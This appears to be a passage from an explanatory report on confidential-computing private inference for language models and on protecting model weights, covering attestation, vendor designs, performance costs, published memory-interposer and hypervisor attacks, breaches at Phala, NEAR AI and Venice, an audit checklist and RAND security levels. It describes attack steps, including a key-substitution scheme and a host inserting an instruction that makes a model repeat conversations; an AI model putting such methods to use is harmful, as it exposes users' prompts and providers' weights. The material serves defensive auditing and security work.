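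The weights are then only as safe as the key service. The most convenient choice is the host's own key service, but the host might bypass the service's rules. An intruder who takes over the provider's administrator account could also change the rules and request the key directly. If the provider runs the service on its own machines, it avoids these risks but has to build a secure service and protect its connection to the host. The provider could also run the key service inside protected hardware so that the key never leaves it, but this is difficult because some protected virtual machines have no permanent storage.

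The provider also has to withdraw approval from old software. Otherwise, after it fixes a flaw in the loader, an attacker can still start the old version, obtain the weight key and exploit the flaw.

Protected hardware can resolve the conflict between hiding the prompt and protecting the weights. NVIDIA has published a design in which the provider delivers an encrypted model to a customer's own data centre. The prompt stays in that data centre, and the customer's administrators can't read the weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a similar approach that encrypts the whole software package containing the model. However, the customer has unlimited physical access to the machine, which makes the chips easier to attack.

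A service can protect the weights without protecting the prompt. In one design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the host decrypts the user's message before passing it to the protected machine, so the host can read every prompt even though it can't copy the model. Customers of a service advertised as "confidential computing" therefore need to know where their prompts are first decrypted.

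### Who must still be trusted

Cohere's *Security Model* lists what its customers depend on. The list includes the processor, the GPU and their firmware, Intel's attestation service, the public code and the process that builds it, and the customer's own computers, but not Cohere or the cloud company.

The chip makers have the most power. Anyone who stole a signing key could forge a report for a machine with no protection. Attestation can confirm the firmware's version, but some of the firmware is closed source, so customers can't inspect what it does.

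Customers also depend on someone having read the code. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how outside reviewers, most of them volunteers, collect the attestation evidence and look for anything the host could change without altering the measurements. Several smaller services build on an open-source program called dstack, which the security company zkSecurity audited in 2025. Miller reports no other professional audit of the software behind these services.

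Finally, the user has to trust whoever compares the measurements. Cohere's proxy runs on the customer's machines, and its code is public. Intel offers a way to prove that its own service runs unmodified software. The check is weaker for a web chatbot because the provider supplies both the server and the page that checks it, and could change the page at any time.

Cohere acknowledges that protected hardware doesn't hide the timing and size of messages, so the traffic attacks described earlier still work unless the service adds padding. Cohere also lists side channels in the chips and physical attacks as remaining risks. The operator can still switch the machine off, even though it can't read the prompt.

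### Six designs and what outsiders can check

Apple, Google and Meta use protected hardware in products for the general public. Cohere and OpenAI offer it to businesses, and Anthropic has published a design.

*OpenPcc* (2026) compares several of these systems using public evidence. It also presents an open-source alternative and gives it full marks on all seven of its own criteria. Its rankings therefore aren't neutral, but the facts behind them are still useful.

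**Apple's Private Cloud Compute** answers Apple Intelligence requests that go to the cloud. Apple publishes the servers' software in a public log, so outsiders can confirm which version is running and examine it. However, only part of the source code is public, and nobody outside Apple can rebuild the software and check that its fingerprint matches the published one. Apple also makes the chips and issues the certificates that authenticate them, so users have to trust Apple for both the hardware and the service. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address.

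**Google's Private AI Compute** combines AMD's protected virtual machines with TPUs, Google's own AI chips. *OpenPcc* found neither source code nor finished programs that outsiders could inspect. A device can check that the measurement is on Google's approved list, but nobody outside Google can find out what the approved program does. According to the paper's text, Google also vouches for its own hardware, but the paper's table gives Google full marks for separating the two roles. Both may be partly right, since AMD vouches for the processor and Google for the TPU.

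**Meta's Private Processing** runs AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries. An outside company keeps a ledger of approved software fingerprints, which makes it harder for Meta to use a special version of the software on one person without leaving a trace. But a fingerprint alone doesn't reveal what the software does. According to the LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, users of all three systems also have to trust the companies that run the relays and the systems that monitor for abuse.

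Anthropic's "Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines" is the research behind the white paper with Pattern Labs. It recommends letting everyone who depends on the code, including users, audit it. Anthropic has not published any code or running system that could be tested against that recommendation.

**Cohere's Model Vault** gives outsiders the most to check. Cohere's documentation says the code is open source and that anyone can rebuild it and compare the result with the approved measurements, which Cohere publishes as signed releases. Kerner reported at the launch that Cohere was still planning to open-source the full serving software, so customers should confirm that every component is now available. The protected version costs no more than the ordinary one, but so far Cohere offers it only in the United States and only with models that fit on a single H100, which rules out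 the largest ones.

OpenAI introduced **Private Inference**, the newest of these services, at its developer conference on 29 September 2026 and announced a test with a small group of customers on 25 November. *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes it as an alpha version with no published price. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) adds that OpenAI is building up capacity but hasn't set a date for general release, and that a separate system checks the hidden prompts for misuse. OpenAI says that customers can verify the isolated hardware independently, but neither report mentions published code or measurements, which outsiders would need to test that claim.

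| Design | Status | What is public | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | In use | Server software and part of its source | Which software is running, but not that it matches the source |
| Google | In use | A description | Very little about what the software does |
| Meta | In use | A description and a ledger of fingerprints | Whether the software is on the ledger |
| Anthropic | Design only | A white paper | Nothing yet |
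| Cohere | On sale | Source code and approved measurements | That the running software matches the source, except for closed firmware |
| OpenAI | Alpha test | A product page | Nothing so far without joining the test |

### How much speed it costs

GPUs do arithmetic at normal speed in confidential mode. The delay comes from encrypted communication, so it depends heavily on how often the processor and GPUs exchange messages.

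*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the same models on the same server with protection on and off. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) did a similar test on the older H100. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) used an H100 with an AMD processor.

| GPUs | Model | Conditions | Fewer tokens per second |
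|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | Llama2 7B | Various batch sizes and input lengths | Under 10% |
| 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 new requests per second | 15.0% |
| 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 new requests per second | 17.5% |
| 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B | Standard server software, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | Adapted software, up to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | Adapted software, 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
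| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | Adapted software, 32 requests at once | About 3% |

Wang and colleagues divide the difference in speed by the slower speed, so their results of 17.7% and 21.1% are the extra machine time needed per token.

The results don't prove that the B200 is better at this than the H100, since the tests used different software and models. On a single B200, the loss ranged from almost nothing to 39%, so the software matters a great deal. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, but they publish the bad results along with the good ones.

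They traced most of the single-GPU delay to the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Each command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In one test with vLLM, the server sent about 185 commands for each decoding step, so the expected delay was

185 × (15.7 − 3.45) ≈ 2,270 microseconds

The measured delay was 2,280 microseconds, which lengthened each step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds when the server was answering only eight requests at once. With a larger batch, each step takes longer anyway and produces more tokens, so the same delay matters less. A server can also bundle many commands into one. In a simplified test, this reduced the total time in confidential mode from 2.41 to 1.04 times normal.

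The 34–39% loss had a related cause. Normally, the GPU starts the next step while the server is still copying back the previous token. In confidential mode, the standard software waited for the copy to finish, leaving the GPU idle. An adapted version copies in the background again and removes almost all of the loss.

When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them slows that traffic by 10% to 18%. The effect on overall performance depends on how the provider divides the model. In one test with short answers, the GPUs shared the attention calculations and had to exchange results in every layer. The performance loss grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as the input grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With a different model, divided so that each GPU did its own attention calculations, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% as the input grew. The loss is also larger when answers are short.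 For the eight-GPU server, it was 14.4% with answers of 256 tokens, but between 1% and 5% across runs with answers of 2,048 tokens.

Loading a model takes much longer too. Data moved from the processor to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6, so 80 gigabytes of weights would take 23 seconds to load instead of 1.6. A server that keeps one model in memory has this delay only when it starts, but one that constantly switches models would have it at every switch. Attestation also takes time, but *OpenPcc* reduces this to a few milliseconds per request by reusing a recent result.

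Users mainly notice the wait before an answer begins. In the H100 test, protection increased this wait by 22% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one. The larger model also reached its limit sooner. At 32 simultaneous requests, the protected server was already full, and the typical wait was 20.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds without protection. Wang and colleagues recommend reserving 15% to 25% more capacity for similar servers and testing each model under a realistic load.

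Their larger model gives an example of the cost. An H100 at $2 an hour processed 994 tokens per second without protection and 820 with it:

2 / (994 × 3,600) × 1,000,000 ≈ $0.56 per million tokens

2 / (820 × 3,600) × 1,000,000 ≈ $0.68 per million tokens

If protected machines cost the same to rent as unprotected ones, hiding the prompts adds about 12 cents per million tokens. A company that processes a billion tokens a month would pay about $120 more a month. The earlier estimate for homomorphic encryption was about $410 per million tokens.

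## How protected hardware has failed and how to check it

Protected hardware is cheap enough for everyday use, but it doesn't always keep attackers out. Researchers have defeated it by tampering with servers' memory chips and by exploiting flaws in AMD's processors. In November 2026, security failures also came to light at three services that rely on it. The chips worked as intended in those cases, but the software was flawed or the company had set it up incorrectly.

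### Physical attacks on memory

A protected processor encrypts each block of data before sending it to the memory chips. In simplified form:

ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, data)

If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the memory chips receive the same ciphertext twice. Suppose a program writes the bits of a secret to the same address, one after another. An attacker who records the traffic sees one ciphertext whenever the bit is 0 and a different one whenever it is 1. Once the attacker works out which ciphertext means 0, they can read the whole secret without the encryption key.

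An attacker can also make the processor accept an old ciphertext, which still decrypts correctly because the formula doesn't depend on when the processor wrote it. Protection against this is called freshness. A processor could provide it by adding a counter to the formula, but would then have to track a counter for every block. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that the designs omit freshness so that they can cover the large memory of a cloud server.

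Both kinds of attack use an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker inserts between a memory module and its slot. Researchers have published four such attacks since 2025. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory, and SGX is an Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | Memory | Protection defeated | Cost of equipment | What the attacker gains |
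|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Can read and change SGX memory and fake SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | SGX | About $1,000 | Keys that sign attestation reports |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Encryption keys and keys that sign attestation reports |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $200 | Can read and change TDX memory and fake a TDX measurement |

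WireTap and TEE.fail only read memory traffic. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes how the researchers built a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to the unencrypted data. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a TEE.fail attacker also has to compromise the server's operating system, and the attack then takes three minutes. The Hacker News (2025) reports that TEE.fail worked even with AMD's "ciphertext hiding" enabled. That feature stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but an interposer reads the signals on their way to the memory chips.

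Battering RAM changes the traffic as well. The interposer behaves normally while the server starts and checks its memory. It then grounds two address lines so that two different addresses lead to the same memory cell, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. The attacker can use the second address to copy encrypted data and put it back later.

DDR5's new command format blocks this trick, so DDRop makes the memory drop new data instead. The board corrupts a write command and cuts the wire the memory module would use to report the error. The module discards the command, the old data stays in place, and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

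DDRop used this to take over a virtual machine protected by TDX. A page table controls what memory a virtual machine can reach, and trusted firmware normally fills each new one with empty entries. DDRop dropped those writes, so the table kept entries the attackers had left there beforehand. Their own virtual machine could then reach any part of the server's memory. They switched a victim's machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and restored the original settings, leaving no sign of tampering. They also overwrote a launch measurement, which would let a malicious machine pass attestation.

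A DDRop attacker needs control of the server's software and brief access to the hardware. A dishonest host has both, and one of its technicians might too. The team says it is releasing the board designs and attack code, so others won't have to repeat the engineering.

### How the chip makers responded

AMD will not fix the weakness that TEE.fail exploits. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. By the same reasoning, DDRop would also fall outside SEV-SNP's scope.

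According to Intel's notice, WireTap and Battering RAM affect third-generation Xeons with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6. Intel has also suggested an optional mode on newer Xeons that attaches an integrity code to data in memory, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The code shows that the processor wrote the data, but not that the data is current, because an old block still has its valid old code. The DDRop paper demonstrates reading memory and switching to debug mode only in TDX's default mode, which lacks these codes. A customer should therefore ask which mode the host uses.

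### Prompts, weights and signing keys

The interposers attach to the processor's memory, not the GPU's, so they don't directly expose what the GPU holds while it runs the model. But the prompt passes through the virtual machine's memory, and so do the weights when the machine decrypts and loads them. An attacker who can read that memory at the right moment could copy either.

A stolen signing key is more dangerous because the attacker no longer needs access to the customer's server. They can buy one genuine server, extract its key, and use it to sign reports for an unprotected machine. If they can attract or redirect customers' traffic, the customers' software will accept the reports and send prompts that the attacker can read. A provider's key service could also accept the reports and release the key to the weights, which would expose the whole model at once. A user would lose only the prompts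 sent to the fake machine. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* warns that TEE.fail also puts NVIDIA's confidential mode at risk.

Customers and providers can reduce this danger by checking where the hardware is. Each chip has its own signing key, so a key service can accept only chips listed as being in data centres it trusts. Phala, a host that specialises in protected hardware, abandoned SGX after WireTap because forged reports could get past its network's checks. After the DDR5 attack, Phala announced "Proof-of-Cloud", a scheme it is developing with Intel, NEAR AI and others to verify a machine's physical location. Location checks help against an attacker with a server at home, but they don't stop a dishonest employee in an approved data centre.

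### Attacks by the host's software

A malicious host can sometimes break the protection without an interposer. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two such attacks that researchers published in November, both on AMD's SEV-SNP.

Mior, from ETH Zurich, interferes with the server while it starts. A security processor on AMD's chip normally fills in a table listing each memory page's owner and the access allowed. The researchers diverted some of these entries to a graphics card they controlled. The card returned the expected values when the security processor appeared to check them, so the server started without errors even though part of the real table was still blank.

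The hypervisor could then rewrite the table's protections. The team switched on debugging for a virtual machine configured to forbid it, and used the security processor's commands to read and change the virtual machine's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, the team copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose attestation reports then described the harmless software. Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. AMD's security model treats both as untrusted, so SEV-SNP should have withstood the attack.

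In Skyfall, an attack from ETH Zurich and Google, the hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start. The processor then leaves some of the machine's saved data in a cache, where the hypervisor can recover it through timing. The team obtained a disk-encryption key this way, but it had changed the victim's software to pause while the key was in the right place. A real attacker would have to stop the machine at that moment without changing its software, which the team says is possible with a known technique.

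AMD is fixing both flaws. It dates its firmware fix for Mior and its processor update for Skyfall to 12 August. It planned to give server makers the full Skyfall package in November and the full Mior package in December. Server makers then have to pass the updates on, so some hosts will run vulnerable machines for longer. The team tested Mior on only one Zen 5 processor but thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be vulnerable.

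### Phala

Phala was among the hosts that the Dragos canary study exposed, even though it runs models only on protected hardware. Miller reports that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, which left it without the protection that Phala advertises. The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected machines. Miller thinks the hardware should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

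Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already warned about this kind of mistake when he reported that Phala's live traffic was passing through software still in a development bypass mode.

Most of Phala's customers would also have had trouble noticing. OpenRouter sent it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, until 11 November, then stopped. Customers who use a router don't connect directly to the protected machine, so unless the router checks the attestation, probably nobody does. Miller names Phala, Atlas Cloud and GMI Cloud as apparently the three hosts that OpenRouter dropped, but the source is a social media post, and OpenRouter hasn't named them.

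### NEAR AI

NEAR AI's protection was switched on, but it didn't help because the attacker got inside the protected machine. The company's servers run models with SGLang, which has control routes for administrators, addresses that accept commands instead of prompts. One of them loads new weights and can turn the data it receives into running code. Miller found two mistakes that left this route open:

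1. SGLang can require a password for its control routes, but NEAR AI had never set one.
2. NEAR AI's own proxy, which should have blocked outside requests to those routes, had a bug that let one through.

Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used the two together to run malicious code. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) states that on 8 November the attacker could have observed the requests on one server, including those in confidential mode. From there the attacker reached other systems, downloaded account details for about 100 users, and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents running outside the protected hardware.

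NEAR AI calls the cause a vulnerability in SGLang. Based on Miller's account, the company's own configuration and proxy were at least as important, so other companies that use SGLang may be able to block the same attack by setting a password. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) notes that NEAR AI hasn't named the affected SGLang versions.

It also hasn't said whether the server handled chats from Leo, the Brave browser's assistant, which runs GLM 5.3 Flash on NEAR AI's protected hardware. Miller cites a configuration file for that model as evidence of the missing password, but the file doesn't show that the intruder reached the server Brave was using.

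The attestation reports were probably accurate throughout. The hardware measures software when the machine starts, and the attacker's code arrived later as data in a request. A customer who checked the fingerprint would have correctly learned that the machine had started with the published version of SGLang. The fingerprint doesn't show whether that version, or NEAR AI's configuration of it, is safe. NEAR AI serves open models, so it had no secret weights to lose. At a provider with a secret model, code running inside the inference server could have copied the weights too.

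### Venice

Venice resells models that run on other companies' protected hardware and offers two levels of privacy. At the simpler level, according to Venice's guide, the model runs on a protected machine, but Venice's own server receives the prompt as readable text. At the second level, end-to-end encryption, the user's device encrypts the prompt so that only the protected machine can read it, and Venice should only forward it.

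The user's device also sends a public key, which the protected machine uses to encrypt the answer. A researcher called KTibow noticed that this key travels in a header, a label attached to the request, outside the encrypted part. According to Miller, Venice's server rewrites the header on every request, so a dishonest employee or an intruder there could read the answer as follows:

1. Replace the user's public key with their own and forward the request.
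2. The protected machine decrypts the prompt and encrypts the answer with the substituted key.
3. Decrypt the answer, read it, encrypt it again with the user's real key and send it on.

The user would see a normal answer. KTibow adds that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction telling the model to repeat the whole conversation, which would reveal the prompt too. Neither KTibow nor Miller reports that anyone has done this. The protected machine would still pass attestation, because it would be running the approved program as written. Putting the answer key inside the encrypted part of the request would prevent the substitution.

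### How to audit a service

Miller's basic method is to look for anything the host could change without altering the attestation. The three cases suggest some further checks. An auditor can go through them in this order:

1. **Reproduce the build.** Confirm that the approved program matches its published source, or find out who has done so. Include the programs that others wrote, such as SGLang, since the NEAR AI attacker used one of those.
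2. **Compare the measurements.** Request a fresh attestation report and check it on a computer that the provider doesn't control. Venice advises customers to check both Intel's and NVIDIA's evidence themselves for production use. The check should also reject AMD machines without the fixes for Mior and Skyfall, because an unpatched host can fake the measurement.
3. **Look for settings outside the measurement.** List everything the program reads when it starts, including scripts, environment variables and network addresses, and find out which of these the host can change unnoticed. In June 2026, an attacker used a bug in Phala's cloud service to alter virtual machines belonging to other customers. As Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes, a replaced start-up script copied customers' secrets while the attestation system itself stayed intact. Then read the settings inside the measurement too,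 because attestation will faithfully confirm a missing password.
4. **Check the debug modes.** The attestation reports cover the hardware's debug settings but don't necessarily reveal a bypass mode in the service's own software, so search the code for options that skip encryption or attestation and confirm that the live service doesn't use them.
5. **Trace where the keys end.** For the prompt, the answer and the weights, find out who creates the key, who can replace it and which program decrypts the data. Then try a substitution. In a test request, replace the answer key with a second one after encrypting the prompt. If the second key opens the answer, anyone who handles the request can do the same.
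6. **Read the history of changes.** Public logs can show which version ran on a given day. Read the open bug reports and earlier reviews, and check whether the company fixed what they found.

Teep, a free program that runs on the user's computer, automates some of this. It checks the attestation of services including NEAR AI and Venice and blocks the request if the check fails. According to its documentation, it doesn't protect against a malicious model or a backdoor in the hardware. It also can't detect bugs in approved code, like the one at NEAR AI, so someone still has to read the code.

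### What reviewers caught and missed

Volunteers came close to preventing the NEAR AI breach. teemoon, which makes an Android app for the service, has reviewed every software image that NEAR AI has released since July, dozens in all. In August it noted that SGLang's control routes needed no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy stood between them and the internet. But by its own account, it didn't notice that one of the routes could run code or that the proxy had a flaw.

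The Venice flaw lasted longer. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March had missed it, including one by Miller and two by Juraj Bednar, who had built a program for encrypting requests to Venice. Reviewers who concentrate on the protected machine can easily miss a weakness in the message format around it, so the four reviews were weaker evidence of safety than their number suggests.

Before Meta launched its private AI features in WhatsApp, it hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine them. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several vulnerabilities that would have undermined users' privacy, all of which Meta has fixed. The auditors warn that any input the hardware doesn't measure, and any missing check, can give attackers a way in.

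The smaller services have had much less scrutiny of this kind, and Miller knows of no private inference provider that offers a bug bounty (payment to outsiders who report flaws) for this software. They also need a way to act on the warnings they get for free. teemoon had published its finding about the missing password more than two months before the attack, and setting a password would have blocked the attacker's route.

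## Keeping stored and deployed weights from being stolen

A provider with a secret model has more to lose from a break-in than NEAR AI did. The provider has to protect every copy of the weights, including copies it doesn't use to serve customers. A thief needs only one complete copy, and the provider can't switch off a stolen copy or get it back.

### Where the copies are

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, covers five settings in which a provider has to protect weights: training, research, the company's own use, the public service, and deployment on a customer's premises. Copies of the weights therefore build up in several places.

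| Place | Why a copy is there | Who might reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training storage | The company saves the model regularly so that training can resume after a fault | Engineers who run the training |
| Research machines | Researchers test and fine-tune the model | Researchers, and anyone who takes over their accounts |
| Inference servers | The GPUs need the weights to answer requests | Operations staff, and intruders who get code running on a server |
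| Partner clouds | Customers buy the model through another company's cloud | The cloud company's administrators and technicians |
| Customers' premises | The customer wants to keep prompts in the building | The customer's administrators, and anyone who can open the machine |

Inference servers probably hold the most copies of the weights. Hyperstack used 32 H100s to run one copy of K3, so a provider with 32,000 H100s could have 1,000 copies in use. When demand rises, the provider also has to send the weights to new servers, and Noor and colleagues identify this transfer as a major cause of delay. Providers therefore want a fast channel for moving weights, which a thief would also want to use.

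AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker expects this to become rarer.

Getting unauthorised access to a model is much less serious than taking its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key for Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, they could reach models including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it because the model was still running on servers it controlled. It couldn't have contained a copy on somebody else's machine.

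Weights are easier to guard than ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a training method can leak in a short conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. A terabyte of weights is too much to memorise, so a thief has to transfer a very large file, which a provider can watch for.

### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts estimated how likely five classes of attacker were to succeed with each method. RAND then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it counters. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

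| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, tests by outside experts |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, interfaces that make copying difficult |
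| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Encryption in use, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those in production use |

The top two levels differ in the priority a state gives the target. A leading state can run more than 100 level 4 operations each year, but it reserves level 5 operations for a handful of targets and may build tools for just one of them. The weights of a leading AI model could well be such a target.

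RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through any one layer. The chance of getting through all n layers is

0.5ⁿ

If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting past each layer, the chance of getting past all of them is 25% for two layers, about 6% for four and 0.4% for eight. This assumes the layers are independent. If one administrator account can switch off all eight, an attacker only needs to steal that account to get past them.

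The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Public evidence can't settle this, because states rarely reveal their successful attacks. RAND concluded that level 5 was not achievable in 2024 and would probably require help from the national security community.

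Work on the top level has since begun. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt at a detailed standard for data centres. Nevo, who led the RAND report, proposes a national programme to reach that level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He also warns that AI models will make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous. RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024. If Nevo is right, attackers in the lower classes will be able to do more than that, and a company that doesn't improve its security will protect its weights from fewer people each year.

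### The security reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Its sources for the rating were two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, who said they were "not even fully" at level 3, well below what a company needs to defend itself against a state like China.

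Anthropic disputed how the article characterised the reviews and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because an outsider can't easily tell, for example, whether Anthropic's software really enforces a rule that two people must approve a copy. The rating could therefore be too low or too high. Reuters couldn't verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to it.

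In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its security wasn't good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no leading developer meets the necessary standard. *Closing the AI Security Gap* had also placed the leading companies at roughly level 3.

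It is less clear whether the companies can stop the attackers that level 3 is meant for. A company just below that level may be exposed to a criminal group or a dishonest employee, and public accounts don't list the missing measures. In an earlier lapse, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology.

Both companies have published policies that require stronger security for more capable models. RAND noted in 2024 that these policies did not yet contain concrete security plans. Anthropic gave more detail in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and announced more than 100 security controls, including approval by two people and limits on outgoing data. The controls were mainly meant to stop sophisticated attackers without state backing.

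In 2025, Anthropic's policy defined the excluded "sophisticated insiders" as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Read literally, this could include technicians at a partner cloud as well as Anthropic's own engineers. These people are among those with the best opportunity to steal a copy.

Reaching a higher level of security would slow the companies down. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen wants the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and restrict employees' access. Rosen also thinks the government should share classified threat assessments with them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, argues that the government should require the companies to do much more.

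Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic are hiring from American intelligence agencies. This matches one of RAND's level 4 measures, which is to employ security staff with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies.

### Reducing copies and controlling access

The cheapest defence is to keep fewer copies of the weights. RAND recommends storing them on a small number of monitored systems, because securing the main copy doesn't help if a thief can take a forgotten, unprotected backup. A provider can start by listing every saved version, including those on retired disks, and deleting those it doesn't need.

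A provider can also reduce the number of people with access to the weights. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how far to go. Some said weights can't be secure unless the number is in the low tens, while others thought such a small group was unnecessary or unworkable. Two other measures make this choice easier.

If copying the weights requires approval from two people, no employee can do it alone. An engineer submits a request naming the file and its destination, and a colleague checks and signs it. The storage system releases the file only after verifying both signatures, so a hacker who takes over one employee's account still needs a second one. The rule fails if the two people conspire, or if the second approves every request without reading it. It also doesn't protect weights that are already in an inference server's memory.

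The other measure is a hardened interface, a program that lets people work with a model without giving them its weights. A researcher who wants to compare two versions can submit test questions and receive scores. Someone fine-tuning the model can submit training data, and the new version stays inside the protected system. RAND argues that most work doesn't need full read access to the weights.

Attackers will then target the interface, so it should contain little code and offer few functions. The exposed control routes on NEAR AI's server are an example of what to avoid. A large general-purpose program has many more functions to check than one written only to accept prompts and return answers.

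These measures control who may ask for the weights, but an administrator of the server could still read them from memory. Encryption in use addresses this risk by releasing the key only to a machine that passes attestation. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it would be a major improvement, though in mid-2024 they thought it was not ready for production. Companies now sell services based on it, but the memory attacks and the Mior flaw show why RAND requires other layers.

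A provider can also set traps and test its own defences. RAND's level 3 includes honeypots, which are decoys that no honest user has a reason to touch. One example is a fake weight file that should raise an alarm if anyone tries to open it. At level 4, the provider's staff also try to steal the weights. They could use a worthless file of the same size and measure how much of it they can extract before anyone notices.

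### Limits on outgoing data

Even if an attacker reaches the weights, the provider can make them slow to remove. The time needed is

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes / speed in bits per second

Sending one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s) and about 93 days at 1 Mbit/s.

| File | 10,000 Mbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 93 days |
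| Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) | 21 minutes | 35 hours | 144 days |

The limit works best in hardware, because an attacker who controls a server can change its software settings. RAND puts hardware limits at level 4.

Its experts had a heated debate about this measure. Some called it extremely useful and saw little cost to legitimate users, while others thought it was ineffective and would seriously disrupt their work. Both sides may have a point, because the cost depends on what the machines do. Suppose a group of servers produces 10,000 tokens per second, at about five bytes each. The text amounts to

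10,000 × 5 × 8 = 400,000 bits per second

or 0.4 Mbit/s, so even a very strict limit would leave enough room. If each token travels in its own message with 102 bytes of formatting, as in DeepSeek's chatbot, the total rises to about 8.6 Mbit/s. The provider should therefore add the formatting outside the limited zone. A research cluster is harder to restrict because people regularly move large data sets and saved models out of it. Servers that generate video also have much more to send.

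The limit has to apply to the machines' combined traffic. If 1,000 servers may each send 1 Mbit/s, an attacker who controls them all can take a different part of the file from each. Together they send 1,000 Mbit/s, which is enough to steal the terabyte in a little over two hours.

Compression also helps the thief. A terabyte of weights stored at two bytes each shrinks to 250 gigabytes if the thief rounds each weight to half a byte. At 1 Mbit/s, the transfer then takes 23 days instead of 93. The copy may be slightly worse than the original but still valuable. Compression would shrink K3 less, because it already uses half a byte for most of its weights.

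A slow transfer protects the weights only if someone notices it in time. One of the breaches the Dragos study uncovered had gone unnoticed for months, during which a thief could have copied a model. The provider needs an alarm that adds up outgoing data over weeks, because a transfer at 1 Mbit/s looks insignificant on any single day.

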